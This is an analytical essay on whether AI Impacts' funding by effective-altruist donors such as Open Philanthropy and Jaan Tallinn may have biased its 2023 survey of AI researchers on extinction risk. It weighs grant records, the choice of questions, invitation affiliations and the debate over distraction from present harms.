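Nobody can yet check an estimate of extinction risk against the facts, so it matters who collects such estimates and who funds the work. According to Scientific American, AI Impacts' ties to effective altruist donors led some researchers to suspect that the movement had influenced the survey's questions. This suspicion can mean three things, any of which could be true without the others: that the team bent its results to please donors, that it shares the donors' outlook and chose its questions accordingly, or that the names on its invitation attracted some researchers and put off others.

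### The funders and the host institute

Grace and colleagues name two funders in the journal version, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, and most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $345,000 for the survey and lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, dates the award to August 2023, two months before the invitations went out (*AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

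The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), AI Impacts received $179,000 from Tallinn and $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which he also co-founded, in the second half of 2023, both for general support. The institute's *2023 Grants* also lists AI Impacts.

AI Impacts has relied on the same few donors for most of its existence. The table combines Open Philanthropy's list of its six grants to AI Impacts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2026, and figures up to July 2022 from the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

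| Source of the money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, three grants | 2016 to 2020 | $182,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | up to July 2022 | over $450,000 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | up to July 2022 | $75,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | June 2022 | $364,893 |
| Open Philanthropy, for the survey | August 2023 | $345,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $620,000 over two years |
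| Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute | second half of 2023 | $341,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | 2026 | $351,000 |

Open Philanthropy's grants come to about $1.5 million, more than half of the total. One version of the EA Forum's entry on AI Impacts also lists $250,000 from the Future Fund, the charity of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That grant is less certain than the others because another version, *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, omits it, and AI Impacts' donation page, which dates from about 2023, does not list the Future Fund among its funders. The page does name some earlier supporters, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that closed in 2024.

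Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The AI Impacts donation page says that new work takes place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and asks donors to make out checks to MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still sent its grants to AI Impacts through MIRI in 2026. These documents show MIRI hosting AI Impacts but not funding it. MIRI is hardly neutral, however, since its leaders argue publicly that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

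The journal version has nine authors. Five list AI Impacts as their affiliation, Julia Sandkühler is at the University of Bonn, Jan Brauner is at Oxford, and two are independent. Nobody lists MIRI, so readers checking the article for ties will find the funders but not the host. The article also thanks nearly fifty people for their help, including Tallinn, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy. Grace and colleagues don't say what help these people gave, or whether any funder commented on the questions.

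### Whether the team had reason to please its donors

Alarming results were useful to some of these donors. Tegmark was among the public figures criticized in 2023 for repeating the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 includes about $1.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, whose campaign to halt development of the most powerful AI systems benefits when a survey finds that researchers are worried.

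Grace agrees in AI Impacts' FAQ that it is reasonable to ask where a team gets its money, but she would be surprised if it mattered here. Her first reason is that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little incentive to do anything extra for donors, let alone anything dishonest. This is only moderately reassuring. The donation page said that AI Impacts was not fully funded through 2023, although Grace may mean that money for surveys in particular was easy to get. It may also be easy to get because donors expect the results to be useful to them. And if AI Impacts disappointed Open Philanthropy, it could lose more than one grant, since that relationship has paid for much of its work since 2016.

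Her second reason is better. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to raise the response rate. She thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to add some bias back. Her figure corresponds to $50 for each of 2,000 people, or 29% of Open Philanthropy's grant for the survey. If all 2,778 respondents had taken the money, the cost would have been about $139,000, or 40% of the grant. Grace concedes that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might also pay its respondents, but says her team doesn't make its decisions that way.

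The published results are stronger evidence than either argument, because several would disappoint a donor who wanted alarm. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 39% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. In another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A team that wanted to please the backers of a pause could have dropped both questions without affecting the extinction figures. The abstract also leaves out the means from the extinction questions, which reached 19.4% on Question 2 and would have made a more frightening headline than 5%.

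Other results would have pleased the same donors. About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. But one would expect a mix of welcome and unwelcome findings from a team that reported what it found.

Tampering would also have been hard to hide. Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis in a public registry, so readers can check whether they switched to a method with more dramatic results after seeing the answers. They also posted the full questionnaire and the anonymized data, so anyone can recalculate the medians. Sharing these is the stronger safeguard, but it only works if somebody uses them. AI Impacts itself published the only full reanalysis so far, by Tom Adamczewski.

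Peer review is a weaker safeguard, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the article 21 months after the headlines and its reviewers let through two tables that contradict each other. Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, was the associate editor responsible for the article, so at least one person who was not close to the funders handled it.

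### A shared outlook

The more plausible version of the charge is that the team chose questions that interest its friends, even if it reported every answer honestly. The evidence about money, data and preregistration doesn't address this. Grace told Scientific American that if the complaint is simply that her team are effective altruists, it is "probably hard to head off". She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also said that she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe about existential risk, and that opinions at AI Impacts are more varied than people think.

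These replies show that the team is not committed to one answer, but the charge is about which questions the team finds worth asking. People can disagree completely about how likely extinction is and still agree that it is the most important subject in AI. Even someone who writes a careful essay against the case for extinction risk has chosen to spend her time on it. A team with other interests might have asked about something else.

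The questionnaire is better evidence about the choice of topics than the authors' beliefs are. Grace and colleagues report results on about sixteen topics, including what has driven AI progress and whether AI will be able to explain its decisions by 2028. On a strict count, only two of these topics concern extinction, because it comes up as a possible outcome only in the overall-impact question and the three extinction questions.

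Thomas Dietterich's complaint was broader, since he objected to questions written from an existential-risk perspective, whether or not they mention extinction. At least four more topics fit that description:

- whether AI that does nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, an idea known as the intelligence explosion
- whether some AI systems in 2043 will have worrying traits, such as taking actions to gain power
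- whether Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals points to an important problem
- how much society should prioritize AI safety research

Including these raises the count to six of sixteen. Which subjects to count is a matter of judgment, because an engineer with no interest in extinction might also want to know whether AI will seek power. But these subjects come up far more often in debates about existential risk than in most machine-learning papers, and a team from another background would probably have included fewer of them.

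The choice of questions determined the topics, but the answers did not simply follow that outlook. The median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct, but put only a 20% chance on a dramatic acceleration of technology within two years of HLMI. Of the eleven traits, seeking power was the only one with a median below "even chance".

AI Impacts also divided its respondents unevenly between topics. Nearly everyone answered two questions that mentioned extinction, but only 1,345 people, about half, rated the list of more everyday worries. That list has gaps. Scientific American names discrimination, privacy and labor rights as risks that critics want society to discuss instead. The list includes discrimination, but it covers privacy only indirectly, through the worry that authoritarian rulers will use AI to control people, and its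 labor items concern near-full automation, not the rights of people working today. Respondents could add their own worry, and 115 did.

Repeating the questions from earlier waves guards against the team adjusting the wording to suit a new donor, but it also keeps whatever was one-sided in the 2016 questionnaire. Asking critics such as Dietterich and Margaret Mitchell to write some of the new questions would answer the charge more directly than any statement about what the staff believe.

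### The names on the invitation

The third possibility is that researchers who distrust effective altruism were more likely to delete an email from AI Impacts, while those who admire the organization's work were more likely to open it. The 2023 invitation was vague about the topic, but it named some of the authors and gave their affiliations as AI Impacts, the University of Oxford and the University of Bonn.

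Grace's main evidence that affiliations matter little comes from the 2022 survey, in which she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations. She tried combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, as well as no logo. The logo combinations all had response rates of 8% to 9%, compared with roughly 17% for the survey after several reminders. Response rates varied more with the listed affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace attributed this to noise.

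She calls the trial "not a careful scientific experiment". To raise the response rate, she sent tiny batches of invitations one after another, changed other parts of the invitation along the way and concentrated on the versions that seemed to work. She claims only that she would probably have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably encouraged people to take part.

Even that depends on what counts as "notably". She would have needed about 3,200 invitations with each logo to reliably detect a difference between response rates of 8% and 10%, and the entire 2022 mailing went to roughly 4,300 people. Her small batches could have shown that a logo doubled the response rate, but not that it raised the rate by a quarter.

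A larger trial of the same kind would still have missed the main danger, which is that the logo might change who responds, because the trial compared only how many people responded. Suppose half of the researchers are worried about AI and half are not, and 8.5% of each group respond to an email without a logo. With a MIRI logo, 10% of the worried group and 7% of the others respond. The overall rate is still 8.5%, so the logo seems to have no effect. But worried researchers are 1.43 times as likely to respond as the others, and a ratio of about 1.37 is enough that it could shift the 5% median. If AI Impacts still has a record of who received which version, it could compare answers on extinction between the two versions, which would be more informative than comparing response rates.

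Grace has other evidence that few people recognized the senders. In written comments in 2024, four respondents mentioned her first name, and two of them said they knew of her, though others may have recognized her without saying so. She also argues that AI Impacts should be better known among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia, and probably better known in industry than in academia. If recognition had produced the high figures, the groups less familiar with AI Impacts should have given lower ones. But every group had a median of at least 5% on the extinction questions, and people who had studied in Asia had the highest, at 10%. This is good evidence that AI Impacts' reputation did not create the 5% median, though it could still have had a smaller effect within each group.

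The table shows which of these charges, if any, each of the authors' safeguards helps to answer:

| Safeguard | Results bent for donors | One-sided choice of questions | Names that attract or repel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Helps | No help | No help |
| Open data | Helps | No help | No help |
| Peer review | Helps a little | Helps a little | No help |
| Same questions in every wave | Helps | No help | No help |
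| Ethics approval | No help | No help | No help |
| Payment and reminders | No help | No help | Helps a little |
| Vague invitation | No help | No help | Helps |

Preregistration, peer review and ethics approval give little protection against a one-sided choice of questions. Preregistration cannot correct it, because a team can register a one-sided questionnaire and then analyze it exactly as planned. Peer review helps a little, because the journal had already accepted the nearly identical 2016 survey and reviewers had therefore seen most of the questions before the team reused them. But by the time reviewers saw the 2023 results, it was too late to change the questions. The ethics committee of the University of Bonn approved the project, but such committees mainly protect participants, for instance by checking how a team handles consent and personal data.

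### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the choice of topic does damage even if every answer is accurate. Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction are a "smokescreen" that distracts from more mundane but much more urgent issues. Nirit Weiss-Blatt reports that some people in the AI community feel the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other problems. Grace replied that a survey about existential risk need not exclude everything else, and that the different concerns "all add together" as a reason to be careful. The two sides therefore disagree about whether worry about one kind of risk does in fact reduce worry about another.

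The respondents' own answers give some support to Grace. In the question about eleven scenarios, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These are the five that most respondents thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
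| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The authors' chart ranks the scenarios by concern, with biased AI systems sixth and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals seventh. A survey designed to hide everyday harms would not have produced this ranking. Van Erven could fairly reply that the question covers the next thirty years, not the present. Grace and colleagues add that people might worry about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers can't show which.

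Grace's team also tested whether leaving present harms out of its definition of safety research affected respondents' answers. In this trial, a random half of the 1,329 respondents saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models, beside others that included long-term existential risks. Both groups then said how much society should prioritize safety research, and their average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (*p* = .564). If the extra example had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur more than half the time. With groups of this size, any true effect was probably smaller than about a seventh of a standard deviation.

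Support for safety research did not depend on whether the examples included bias, but this result does not show which kind of research the respondents wanted. Someone who cares only about bias and someone who cares only about extinction could both have answered "much more" to either version. AI Impacts could find out by showing one group only the example about existential risk and another group only the example about bias.

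The most direct test of the distraction argument is a separate 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more. The AI researchers who answered the University College London survey in 2024 likewise named misuse and misinformation far more often than existential risk, although the press had been covering the risk of extinction for more than a year.

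The experiments count against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. They are weaker evidence against van Erven's smokescreen argument, because he was talking about attention in public life. A parliamentary committee that spends its week on extinction can't spend the same week on hiring software, even if its members worry about both. Money is also limited, although Tallinn's 2023 grants included $178,000 for AI Forensics, a European organization that investigates the algorithms of large online platforms. He gave AI Impacts almost exactly the same amount.

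Van Erven has a point about headlines, where space is also limited. The paper's abstract mentions researchers' concern about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality as well as extinction, but Scientific American describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on one theme, the 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Journalists chose that figure, but AI Impacts had asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage and for everyday harms only as a level of concern. A percentage makes a better headline. By October 2023 the team had good reason to expect journalists to choose the extinction figure, because the extinction figures from its previous survey had been in the news for much of the year.
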